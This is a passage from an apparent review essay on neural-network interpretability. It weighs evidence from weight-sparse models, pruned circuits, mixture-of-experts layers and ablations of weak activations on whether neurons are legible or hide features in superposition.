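Zhang (2026) found in *Sparse but Not Simpler* that removing most of an image classifier's weights after training did not make its decisions simpler. For each of 100 classes, Zhang looked for the smallest set of nodes, or circuit, that reproduced the model's decisions about that class. Removing 70% of the model's weights left the circuits with about a third as many weights, and removing 90% left them with about a ninth, but the number of nodes rose slightly. The original model's circuits contained 15.0% of all nodes on average, and the pruned models' circuits contained 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points more. Networks that are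 sparse during training might still learn simpler decisions, but counting their connections is not enough to show this.

Gao and colleagues estimate that a weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times more computation than a dense model of similar ability, both to train and to run. AI chips work fastest on solid blocks of numbers and lose most of that speed when the nonzero weights are scattered. The researchers think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. A year later, Barez and colleagues still described it as a challenge to keep these models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters.

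Limiting which units are active, instead of which connections exist, may take less compute. In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) precede each MLP layer with a step that passes on only a few features from a very long fixed list. They estimate that a model of 1.3 billion parameters takes 8 to 14 times as much compute to train this way as a dense model of similar ability.

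Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, applied a simpler limit to a small model trained on children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active affect the output for any token. Unlike SoLU, which only shrinks the other neurons, this design sets them to exactly zero, so no feature can remain as a faint pattern over hundreds of neurons.

The researchers tested whether the neurons were legible by having a language model describe 100 of them and then use each description to tell text that activated the neuron from text that did not. The language model was right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons from a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. Because the researchers drew the activating examples in proportion to activation strength, this test, like the SoLU ratings, is less informative about weak activations.

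The dense model reached the same loss as the sparse one with an eighth as many neurons. To test the effect of having fewer neurons, Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers. Each dense neuron was associated mainly with about 150 sparse neurons, which were often unrelated. One dense neuron combined sparse neurons for body parts, verbs after "they", and expressions of time. So features that are legible in a wide sparse layer can end up in polysemantic neurons when a narrower layer has to represent them, which is consistent with the capacity argument.

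### What stayed mixed

Weight-sparse models still contain polysemantic units. Gao and colleagues report that concepts, especially in the harder tasks, are often spread over several nodes that also have other functions, though much less than in dense models. They suggest two possible reasons. A small amount of superposition among a few nodes might always be useful, in which case no sparse model will be completely free of it. Or the models might be too narrow, since they have thousands of units per layer, while sparse autoencoders often have millions.

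The researchers also warn that simplifying a circuit by hand can hide superposition. In the bracket-counting model, two successive attention layers write to the same coordinate of the residual stream. Their outputs looked almost proportional, so the researchers removed the later layer from the circuit and scaled up the earlier one to compensate. If the later layer had also carried a different feature, this would have removed that feature from the explanation without affecting performance on the task.

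They checked by replacing the later output with a rescaled copy of the earlier one on general training text. This raised the loss by 0.0007 nats per token, compared with 0.004 when the output was removed altogether. The copy therefore prevented about four fifths of the increase, which supports treating the two outputs as mostly redundant. The remaining fifth could be noise from an imperfect fit or a small feature that the simplified circuit leaves out.

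It is less clear whether sparse training makes a model drop features. Gao and colleagues compared losses on individual tokens and found that sparse and dense models tend to have high losses on the same tokens. Their losses were about as correlated as those of two dense models with different random starting weights. This suggests that sparse models don't lose a large, distinct class of features, but a correlation over all tokens would hardly change if a few rare features disappeared.

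OpenAI's summary of the research, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), says of these models that "large parts of their computation remain uninterpreted". The small circuits could give a false impression that people understand the whole model, but there is no evidence yet that sparse training made the unexplained parts harder to read than they would be in a dense model.

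### Bridges to dense models

A separate sparse model does little to explain an existing dense one unless the two work in similar ways. Gao and colleagues therefore tried training a sparse model alongside an already trained dense model, with a connection they call a bridge before every attention and MLP layer. Each bridge has one learned map that translates the dense model's residual stream into the sparse model's, and another that translates it back. Training pushes these translations to be accurate, and also requires that either model can take over from the other partway through and still give the dense model's predictions.

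The researchers then found a coordinate in the sparse model that distinguished single from double quotation marks. They gave the dense model a string that opened with a double mark, calculated how the sparse coordinate would change if the mark were single, and added the translated change to the dense model's activations. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar test with a feature for lines that should end in a colon had a weaker effect. In both cases, they used a readable unit in the sparse model to find and alter a less readable feature in the dense one.

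Bridges might also let researchers check whether individual features become easier or harder to read, which nobody has done for SoLU. Researchers could take a feature from the dense model and see whether the sparse model represents it in one coordinate, spreads it over many, or lacks it. The answer would apply only to sparse models trained with bridges, because the bridges push them to represent what the dense model represents.

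Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, analyze a trained model without training a second one. They approximate a weight matrix W as the product AB of two matrices that are mostly zeros, and treat each coordinate between A and B as a unit. Circuits built from these units needed fewer edges than circuits from competing methods to do the same tasks equally well. The method leaves the original model unchanged, so it can't displace any of the model's features, although the approximation may miss some.

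### Circuits that misdescribe the model

The claim that sparse models have simpler circuits assumes that pruning finds the computation the whole model performs. In February 2026, a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program published a replication that tested this on small models trained on simple stories. The main result mostly held up, even though the replication counted nodes instead of edges. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on two of three tasks. On the third, telling questions from statements, only two of the sparse models did, and by a smaller margin. But the researcher also found several ways in which the circuits misdescribed the models.

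The first task was to choose "he" or "she" to match a name earlier in the sentence, and it required a circuit of about ten nodes. The researcher then changed the correct answers to "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. There is no reason for a model to learn this rule, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it more than 95% of the time. It is somewhat reassuring that this circuit was larger, but it is still small enough that a researcher could mistake it for a mechanism the model had learned.

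Even circuits for real tasks could work differently from the full model. When the full model chose a pronoun, one attention head attended strongly to the name. In the pruned circuit, the same head attended equally to every token, which worked only because the remaining value nodes were almost inactive on everything except names. In another circuit, a node that was positive for men's names in the full model was negative for women's names after pruning. Someone who labelled that node from the circuit would be wrong about what it does in the full model.

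The clearest mismatch between the pruned circuits and the full model came from sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first name. The examples used for pruning always paired a man's name with a woman's, so a circuit could choose the right pronoun by matching the gender of the first name or by taking the opposite of the second. These rules give different answers when both names have the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% in those cases, compared with 89% when the genders differed. Pruning reached its target loss in 77 of 100 runs, but many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero when the genders matched, because they used a rule that fit the pruning examples but not the full model's behavior.

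LayerNorm again makes weak signals look strong. Suppose that 50 nodes each add 0.1 in the direction of the right answer, for a total of 5, and the rest of the vector is perpendicular to this and has length 12. The whole vector has length 13, and dividing by that length gives a signal of 5/13, or about 0.38. Now suppose that pruning keeps only five of the 50 nodes and shrinks the rest of the vector to 1.2. The signal before division is 0.5 and the length is 1.3, so the signal after division is still about 0.38, and a tenth of the nodes appear to produce the full signal. If LayerNorm divided by the original length of 13, the signal would be only about 0.04 and the circuit would fail.

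When the researcher held the divisors at their original values, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. Fixing the divisors removed one way for circuits to reach a low loss without being faithful, but it did not reliably produce faithful circuits. In the larger of two models, the circuits matched genders better than before, but in the smaller one they did worse.

The replication probably made these problems worse by setting unused nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues held them at their average activations. The researcher chose zero because it gave smaller circuits, but later thought that averages might have been more faithful, though the pronoun circuit would then have needed around 100 nodes. Gao and colleagues had also warned that their own circuits fall short of stricter standards. For example, the circuits' performance was much harder to maintain when each unused node's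 activation was replaced with values from other text.

The researcher concluded that the pruning method is flawed and that the results are weak evidence about whether sparse training is a good idea. A sparse model could be easier to understand even if this method gives a misleading picture of it. The 16-fold difference is harder to assess, because pruning can also give misleading results in dense models. Zhang's work gives some idea of how this could bias the comparison. When Zhang let LayerNorm amplify the remaining nodes freely, circuits from the most heavily pruned image classifiers kept far more of their accuracy than circuits from the dense model, so the pruned classifiers' circuits looked smaller by comparison. It is unknown whether weight-sparse language models benefit in the same way. Testing this would require repeating the comparison with a pruning method that prevents this bias.

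### Reading single weights across all text

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) avoids these problems because it doesn't use pruned circuits. It examines whether a person can describe when a single weight matters on any training text, rather than on one chosen task.

They set one MLP weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model read those passages and wrote up to 100 candidate rules as short computer programs, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'". To score a rule, the researchers removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applied. If L is the model's normal loss, L₀ is its loss without the weight, and Lᵣ is its loss with the weight restored only where the rule applies, then

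recovery = 1 − (Lᵣ − L)/(L₀ − L).

A rule that applies to every token would recover 100% of the effect but explain nothing. The researchers therefore also restored the weight only where the rule did not apply, which should recover almost nothing if the rule is good. They counted a weight as interpretable if its rule recovered at least 75% of the effect, the opposite rule recovered at most 25%, and the rule applied to no more than half of all tokens. A rule that picks half the tokens at random would fail, because it and its opposite would each recover about 50%.

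The tests covered the sparse Python model from Gao and colleagues, a sparse and a dense model from the February replication, and Pythia 70M. Under the strictest measure, a rule had to work reliably over ten samples of new text.

| Model | Passes on the text used to write the rule | Passes on new text | Reliable over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
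| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia 70M (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models give the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training text. Their interpretability rates cover only nonzero weights, and the dense model has about 50 times as many of these. If the rates hold throughout each model, the dense one contains roughly eight times as many interpretable weights. But only about 1 in 67 of its nonzero weights is interpretable, compared with 1 in 10 in the sparse model, so a person would have to sort through far more uninterpretable weights to find them.

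Reading individual weights can also reveal distinctions that a neuron's label leaves out, even when the label isn't wrong. A neuron in the Python model that appears to detect numbers has nine nonzero input weights, and the rules for these weights distinguish one-, two- and three-digit numbers, among other cases. In the sparse story model, a neuron that seems to detect verbs of speech such as "whispered" has separate weights that suppress it on verbs of thought such as "believed".

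The test can miss weights that have a clear role. One weight in the Python model stops the model from closing a string too early. When rules could refer only to the current token, the best one scored −0.98, because a quotation mark can either open or close a string. When rules could also refer to up to eight earlier tokens, the best score rose to 0.83. Rules this simple cannot easily express meaning or track a long passage, so the true share of interpretable weights may be higher. But a rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes, so passing the test is a weaker standard than full legibility.

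Even in the sparse models, most weights have no reliable rule, including about three quarters of those with the largest effects on the loss. The study did not track individual features from a dense model to a sparse one, so its results cannot show whether these weights carry features that sparse training displaced.

### A layer with a readable rule

Weight-sparse training reduces the number of inputs to a neuron but does not simplify what the neuron does with them. Oskin (2026), in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, worked on the second problem by replacing some of the neurons in each MLP layer with units that perform a logical operation. Each pair of units computes two numbers between 0 and 1 from the residual stream x:

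A = sigmoid(wₐ·x) and B = sigmoid(w_b·x).

The outputs are A·B, which means "A and B", and A·(1 − B), which means "A and not B". They are fuzzy because A and B can take any value from 0 (false) to 1 (true). If A is 0.9 and B is 0.2, the outputs are 0.18 and 0.72. Anyone who knew what A and B stood for could say exactly what the units compute.

Usually nobody knows what A and B mean. Oskin trained a model of 125 million parameters in which these units took up a quarter of each MLP layer's budget. Most of the inputs A and B were polysemantic, as directions in an ordinary network often are. Fewer than ten units in the whole model both combined two informative inputs and had a recognisable meaning, and almost all of these were in the first layer. One separated common function words and punctuation from words with more specific content. Of the 257 active units in the first layer, 221 hardly used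 B to distinguish anything, so they behaved much like ordinary neurons with one input. The design makes the rule for combining inputs legible without making the inputs any easier to read.

A readable unit may also contain only part of a feature. The function-word unit was labeled correctly, but most of the feature was outside it. Switching the unit off changed the model's predictions by less than 0.001 nats, because many other units carried the same information. Removing the feature's direction from the layer's entire output did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction of the same size.

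The fuzzy-logic model predicted text almost as well as an ordinary model of the same size, with a perplexity of 18.36 against 18.32 after two passes through the training text. But it scored lower on a grammar test, 79.0% against 82.3%. The gap was concentrated in a few constructions, including quantifiers and words that normally require a negative context, such as "ever".

Oskin's explanation is a version of the capacity argument. The two outputs of a pair always add up to A, because A·B + A·(1 − B) = A. The next step can therefore recover A and A·B, but not B by itself. Two ordinary neurons with the same number of parameters would supply two independent features. If that explanation is right, the readable rule made the model drop some features that grammar needs. Oskin did not search the ordinary model for those features, so the grammar scores show a loss of ability but don't identify which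 features were lost.

Making the whole layer logical did not work. With half the budget in logical units, perplexity after one pass through the text rose from 19.0 to 21.6. With three quarters or more, training eventually collapsed, and in a fully logical model it did so after about 16,000 steps. The unreadable ordinary neurons seem to keep training stable, much as has been proposed for the residual in Steerling-8B.

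Adding a short memory helped with both grammar and legibility. The logical units can combine only what is present at the current token, but grammar often depends on earlier words. Oskin added units that compute a value Mₜ between 0 and 1 at each token t and remember it as

Eₜ = max(Mₜ, γEₜ₋₁),

where training sets γ, the fraction of the previous value that remains. The memory started out almost permanent, but training shortened it until the typical unit lost half its signal in about 1.5 tokens. Some of these units respond to a comparative such as "larger" and then raise the probability of "than". The best version scored 81.0% on grammar after both one and two passes, compared with 80.7% and then 82.3% for the ordinary model. The readable units made up only a few percent of the network, and Oskin trained each version once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

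## Evidence from ordinary networks not designed for interpretability

Networks designed to be readable usually perform worse or need more computation. Engineers also routinely change networks just to make them work better. If some of those changes happened to make neurons more legible, then networks can become more legible without performing worse, although features could still have moved somewhere harder to read.

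Ordinary networks can also provide a baseline that the SoLU experiments lacked. The worry about SoLU was that features end up in weak activations, and researchers have measured how much an ordinary language model depends on its weak activations.

### An image classifier whose last layer became readable

InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier, was an early test case for understanding a network neuron by neuron, and is the source of the field's best-known examples of polysemantic neurons. Its early layers were fairly clear, but almost no neuron in the last layer made sense. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argues that he and others misread those examples. Cammarata did some of the original research at OpenAI and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire. He describes the essay as informal and its thesis as a working hypothesis.

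Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary architectural improvements developed to help deep layers learn, keeping the network's size and training data the same. He found 99–100% of the neurons in the new version's last layer easy to interpret.

He thinks that architectural problems had made the original's later layers "overflow", and he credits the improvements as a group. 高 (2026) covers the essay in detail for the Chinese technology outlet Leiphone, in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, and names ConvNeXt as one modern architecture with more than 99% readable neurons in its last layer. It matters which improvement made the neurons readable. A new normalisation step, for example, might make neurons look clean while letting other features through as faint patterns, as LayerNorm may do in SoLU models. An improvement that only helps every layer learn properly would not raise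 this concern.

The tools for studying neurons improved too. Researchers often study an image neuron by adjusting a synthetic image until the neuron responds as strongly as possible. 高 explains that the training images contain so many cats and dogs that this procedure tends to add fur and whiskers whatever the neuron detects. Cammarata's team used synthetic images that activate the network much as real images do, and also looked at what suppresses each neuron. These tools made even the original InceptionV1 more readable. But Cammarata reports that retraining the original architecture still produces messy deep layers, so better tools can't account for the whole change.

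If the result holds up, it is a clear case of a network becoming more legible as a side effect of changes made for performance. The network could still have hidden features, because the 99–100% figure is only the share of neurons that a person can explain. The network could also use combinations of neurons to represent things that the explanations of individual neurons don't cover. Ruling that out would require replacing each neuron's activity with what its explanation predicts and measuring how well the network still classifies images.

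### Rereading the cat, car and dog neurons

The best-known polysemantic neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. 高 reports that Cammarata now considers it a detector for V shapes. Fox faces, flames and the V-shaped jets of a fireboat also activate it, while round faces, balls and wheels suppress it.

"V shape" is a more informative description than "cat or car" because it predicts responses to images that "cat or car" does not. But a sufficiently vague description can cover almost any two things. *NeuronScope* (2026), which describes a system for explaining neurons in language models, warns that asking for a single description of each neuron often yields vague generalisations that miss its actual pattern of activity. The strength of the V-shape explanation therefore depends on how well it predicts responses to V shapes and round shapes that nobody used to come up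 with it.

A second example in InceptionV1 bears more directly on hidden features. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in which a car detector seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons in the next layer. They published it in 2020 as an example of superposition. They interpreted the network as storing "car" in a combination of dog neurons, from which later neurons would recover it. Labels describing those neurons only as dog detectors would have left out the car feature.

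Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads this combination. According to 高, tracing and ablation showed that the "dog" neurons detect objects that face the camera and look the same on both sides. Many training images of dogs fit that description, and so do cars seen from the front, which is why the car signal activates these neurons.

The argument resembles the one about German detectors in Pythia 70M, where most of the neurons that tracked German made no noticeable difference to the model's predictions. The dog neurons do carry information about cars, but the network must also use that information for it to count as a hidden feature. If the network doesn't use the combination, it has no hidden car feature and the dog neurons are just inaccurately labeled. Cammarata adds that he never saw another circuit of this kind and knows of no other in print.

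*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) provides other evidence of hidden features in the same network. It applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers, where individual neurons detect curves at various angles, with gaps between those angles. The autoencoders found additional curve detectors that filled the gaps and weren't visible in single neurons. If those detectors are real, even an orderly set of legible neurons in an ordinary network can be incomplete. The gaps were noticeable only because people know that curves come at every angle. Most features don't belong to such an orderly series, so a missing one would leave no obvious gap.

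Cammarata doubts that the features an autoencoder extracts are always real. 高 reports Cammarata's finding that these features respond several times more broadly than the neurons they came from, which suggests that the autoencoder may create some of them.

### What a network does with less room

According to the capacity argument, a layer with too few neurons must make features share dimensions or drop some of them. Cammarata trained versions of his improved InceptionV1 over a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly legible. The smaller networks had coarser neurons. For example, one neuron might respond to many kinds of car, whereas a larger network would have separate neurons for particular kinds.

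高 describes a harsher test in which he cut an early layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to ten and retrained the network from scratch. The layer has no residual stream, so information can't bypass it. All ten neurons were still interpretable. One responded to curves and loops in general, replacing ten detectors for curves at different angles. Two others covered the various kinds of circle.

Cammarata takes this as evidence against superposition, since the network could have packed unrelated features into the ten neurons and did not. But the result is consistent with the capacity bound, which limits how much room features get but does not determine which ones share it. It is also consistent with cross-entropy creating an incentive to mix features, because some mixtures are far more useful than others.

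The earlier example had four equally common features and one on-off neuron. If A and B lead to one prediction and C and D to another, a neuron that fires for A and B brings the loss down to zero, but one that fires for A and C leaves it at ln 2 ≈ 0.69, the same as with no neuron. So a network that has to merge features gets the lowest loss by merging those with similar consequences, and people can often name such a group.

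When a single neuron replaces ten detectors for different angles, the network may have stopped distinguishing the angles, in which case the redesign has dropped those features. The redesign may instead have hidden them, if the network still distinguishes the angles by the relative activity of several of the ten neurons. The label "curves and loops" would then be correct but omit information the network uses. Training a probe to predict the angle from all ten neurons, and then removing what it finds, would show whether the features were dropped or hidden.

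### Counting the jobs of a language model's neurons

Early attempts to interpret the neurons of language models went badly. Cammarata cites two from 2023. In Bricken and colleagues' small model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. A project Cammarata started at OpenAI used one language model to explain the neurons of another and found only about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure.

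His new estimate is for Qwen3-32B, an openly available model. He counts a neuron's "poles", meaning its positive and negative activations, separately. A neuron in this kind of model has two sets of input weights, g and u, and its activation for an input x is

a = swish(g·x) · (u·x), where swish(z) = z · sigmoid(z).

The first factor acts as a gate. When g·x is large and positive, the gate is open, and the activation has the same sign as u·x. The neuron then adds a positive or negative multiple of its output vector to the residual stream.

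In preliminary audits, about 90% of poles had one main function, often with a few related minor ones. About 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata says the results were similar in models with up to trillions of parameters.

The 90% figure counts poles, not neurons. If the two poles of a neuron were clean independently of each other, only about 81% of neurons would have two clean poles. Even a neuron with two clean poles can be polysemantic by the usual definition, because it may signal one subject when positive and an unrelated one when negative. Counting poles is still reasonable if the aim is to read the network, because a reader can see the sign of an activation.

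The estimate also depends on how weak an activation can be and still count. Cammarata acknowledges this and says that including weak activations mostly adds related subjects. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, responds weakly to other sea voyages and to steam engines. In the SoLU experiment, by contrast, weak activations of the left/right neuron after LayerNorm often came from unrelated text. If his description is generally right, less is hidden in the weak activations of ordinary neurons than in those of SoLU neurons. But the comparison is very loose, because the models differ in size and age, and the people judging what was related did not use a common standard.

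He calls the pattern behind most of the offshoots recursive generalisation. During training, a neuron extends from one subject to a neighbouring one, and then to a neighbour of that. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but the first and last subjects look unrelated to anyone who doesn't know the steps between them. To make the neuron legible, the final description has to include the offshoots. A person who labelled this neuron "iy" would miss a feature, even though the neuron developed in an orderly way.

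Other researchers were sceptical. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report, says that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' internals. His figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be right, because someone can know what each neuron responds to without knowing how a million of them together produce an answer.

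### Models that send each token to a few experts

Many large language models now use a mixture-of-experts design, which developers adopted to save computation. Each block has many smaller MLP layers, called experts, instead of one large one. A router scores the experts for each token, and only the few with the highest scores process that token. Models without this division are called dense.

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) tested whether experts have more legible neurons than dense layers. They used 12 models and 58 concepts, including parts of speech and features of computer code. For each concept, they picked the k neurons whose average activations differed most between tokens with and without it, and trained a simple classifier on those neurons alone. A single neuron carries the concept if the classifier works well with k = 1, whereas the concept is spread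 across many neurons if the classifier needs 32 or 64.

With one neuron, the best expert often scored nearly as well as it did with many, while dense models did much worse with only one. The gap held between two OLMo models, one with 7 billion parameters but only 1 billion active per token, and a dense one with all 7 billion active. It was larger for models with sparser routing. The neurons in Mixtral-8x7B, which uses a quarter of its experts on each token, were less clean than those in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6%.

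That would be another case in which a change made for efficiency also made neurons more legible. It also fits the capacity argument, because a mixture-of-experts model has many more neurons than it uses at once and can use different neurons for different subjects.

However, part of the effect may come from the test itself. Herbst and colleagues trained and tested each classifier only on tokens that the router had sent to the expert being tested. They began with equal numbers of tokens with and without the concept, but routing can make these numbers unequal. If 90% of the tokens that reach an expert have the concept, a classifier that labels every token as having it gets an F1 score of 0.95 without using any neuron's activation.

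The researchers also took the best result over all experts and layers, which gives a mixture-of-experts model more chances to score well by luck. Luck matters more in small samples, and sparse routing makes the samples smaller. If an expert receives 6% of the 5,000 tokens for a concept, it gets about 300, of which 75 are for testing. With Mixtral's routing, it would get about 1,250, with over 300 for testing. Experts specialise, so the real numbers vary, but this bias would produce the same trend towards cleaner neurons in sparser models.

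A later study, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), found more direct evidence that the router accounts for some of the apparent selectivity of expert neurons. The neurons' strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens, but only among the tokens that the router sends to that expert. In two models, the neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering method sorted the same tokens into groups instead of the router.

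The router's sorting is part of the model, and a neuron that never receives unrelated tokens won't respond to them in practice. But a model like this is legible partly because of that sorting, so a full explanation also has to cover why a token reached one expert and not another, which a list of neurons and their labels would leave out.

### How much the weak activations carry

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weak activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an ordinary mixture-of-experts model, to see how much the model depended on them. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, which reports the experiment, is a companion to Cammarata's essay. Elhage and colleagues never ran this test on SoLU models.

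For each token, the router chooses experts with a total of 4,096 neurons per layer. The researchers kept the 320 with the strongest activations and set the other 3,776 to zero. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%. If its essential features had been in weak activations, removing so many at once should have ruined its predictions. Bagiński and colleagues' test of a small SoLU model did not include a joint ablation like this.

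If the model's normal loss is about 2 nats per token, a 2.9% rise is 0.058 nats. In the SoLU paper, making a model 5% smaller raised its loss by about 0.01 nats. At that rate, removing the weak activations is like making the model a quarter smaller, which is slightly less than the penalty for SoLU models before the extra LayerNorm. This conversion is rough because the two kinds of model are very different, but it suggests that the weak activations in an ordinary model contribute noticeably to its performance.

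The 2.9% may not measure exactly how much the weak activations contribute, for two reasons. First, the model had never learned to operate without them, and one trained that way from the start might do better. Second, the test compares neurons with one another, so a neuron whose output is always small would be switched off even on the tokens that activate it most, where it could have a clear meaning.

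The result does not carry over directly to SoLU. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the neurons' activations go straight to the output weights, so weak activations contribute little unless many add up. In a SoLU model, activations pass through LayerNorm first, so the same test would have to switch off the weak ones after LayerNorm. If switching off the same share of neurons raised the loss by far more than 2.9%, that would be good evidence that SoLU had pushed more of the model's computation into weak activations than an ordinary design does.

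Oikarinen and Weng's earlier paper, *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, seems to contradict these findings. They found that a neuron's very highest activations account for only a tiny part of its effect on the network, and that the inputs that cause lower activations are often very different from those that cause the highest. They therefore recommend describing a neuron as a weighted combination of several concepts.

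Much of the conflict may come from what counts as a high activation. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence above the 97th percentile of their activations or below the 3rd. Those ranges cover 60,000 of every million tokens, while the raters in the SoLU study typically saw 20 passages per neuron. So a neuron's influence can be concentrated in the strongest few per cent of its activations and still come almost entirely from text that no rater saw.

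### Whether a description predicts what the neuron does

Strong activations are useful to a reader only if they are legible. Tigges and colleagues examined what drives each neuron and which later neurons use its output, then grouped the resulting circuits into "modes", the distinct roles that neuron plays. Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest, but a minority were truly polysemantic.

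The team also had AI agents experiment on neurons and write a short description of each. Using only the description, a language model could predict with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron. But the passages that did not activate it were random text, which makes the test easy. The label "American states" would pass for a neuron that responds only to Colorado, because random text seldom mentions any state. Passages about other states, such as Utah, would show whether the label is too broad.

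In a stricter test, the same researchers had a language model read a neuron's description and guess its activation on each token, then replaced the real activations with the guesses. For strong activations, this undid 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, counting only the damage they considered restorable. The 99–100% figure for InceptionV1 lacks a check like this. The result means that descriptions capture most of what neurons do at strong activations, where they matter most, but miss about a quarter of the restorable effect even there.

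The remaining quarter could be fine detail, such as exactly how strongly a neuron responds to each mention of Colorado, or it could be a second role that the description omits. These possibilities have very different implications for hidden features, and an average over neurons can't distinguish them.

### A smaller share but a larger number

Tigges and colleagues measured this sparsity in a single model, and inneratom-ai repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, 17 of them dense. The researchers counted how many neurons, across all layers, each model had to keep per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%.

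In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so it still needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
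| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

These results qualify Goodfire's in two ways. First, no Gemma 3 model could stay within the same loss with only 7.8% of its neurons, the share kept in the chosen experts of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Moderately weak activations matter more in those dense models than in the experts that Goodfire tested. Second, Goodfire's experiment did not alter the one expert that processes every token. Counting that expert, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same loss.

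The claim in the study's title, that language models are not clean, is stronger than its measurements support. The falling share suggests that larger models leave relatively less in weak activations, which is reassuring for anyone worried about hidden features. But the rising number means there is more to read. To account for one prediction by the largest Gemma model at this standard, a person would have to consider 286,000 activations, even if every neuron had a perfect label.

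Part of the rise in number may also come from setting the limit at 2.9% of each model's loss. Larger models have lower losses, so their limit is smaller in absolute terms. A model with a loss of 3 nats has a limit of 0.087 nats, while one with a loss of 2 nats has a limit of 0.058. Larger models therefore had to meet a stricter standard, but this seems unlikely to explain a twentyfold increase.

The study counts neurons without having anyone interpret them, so it can't test Cammarata's claim that 90% of poles have one main job. The researchers plan a second study to do that.

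### Reading what a neuron adds

Most descriptions of neurons concern what activates them, but Shone and Dunlap, at Anthropic, looked at what neurons add to the residual stream. If the vector a neuron adds combined two unrelated concepts, the neuron would promote both whenever it was active, and later layers would have to separate them.

In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Neurons respond to two unrelated kinds of text much more often. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The two are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron promotes the token "John".

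The John neuron shows how a feature can be hidden in a network that nobody redesigned. An automatic description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention "John", so someone who relied on the description would miss what the neuron does. Reading the neuron's output is enough to find the feature, which isn't spread over many neurons or found only in weak activations. A redesign that drew attention to activations alone could lead people to miss features in the same way, without making anything harder to read.

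The finding is weaker evidence against features carried by combinations of neurons. If 100 neurons each add a clear concept, their sum may still represent something that none of them does alone. Shone and Dunlap studied a related question, how models recall facts. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, so the fact was not in any one place. But most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact, and the researchers conclude that facts are distributed but still readable. If that is typical, a feature spread over many neurons may be tedious to trace but still legible. That would also fit Linsefors's expectation that MLP neurons don't store features in superposition, even though models know more facts than they have neurons.

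They also moved neuron outputs from one layer to another and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. That makes combinations of neurons easier to trace, because a reader does not need a new dictionary for every layer. In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tried using neurons in practical safety work.

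Arora and colleagues tested whether whole computations can be described in terms of neurons. They used gradients to estimate how much each neuron affects an answer, then used these estimates to assemble a circuit for a task. The resulting circuits were as sparse as those built from sparse autoencoder features. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that ordinary neurons are arbitrary mixtures of features. If each feature were scattered over hundreds of neurons, a circuit of neurons should need far more units than a circuit of extracted features.

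The largest Gemma model needs 286,000 neurons per token to keep its loss low, but a circuit for one task can still be sparse. The circuit has to explain only one aspect of an answer, such as why the model prefers one word to another, whereas a low loss depends on everything that contributes to the prediction, including grammar, style and subject.

### Averages and rare behaviour

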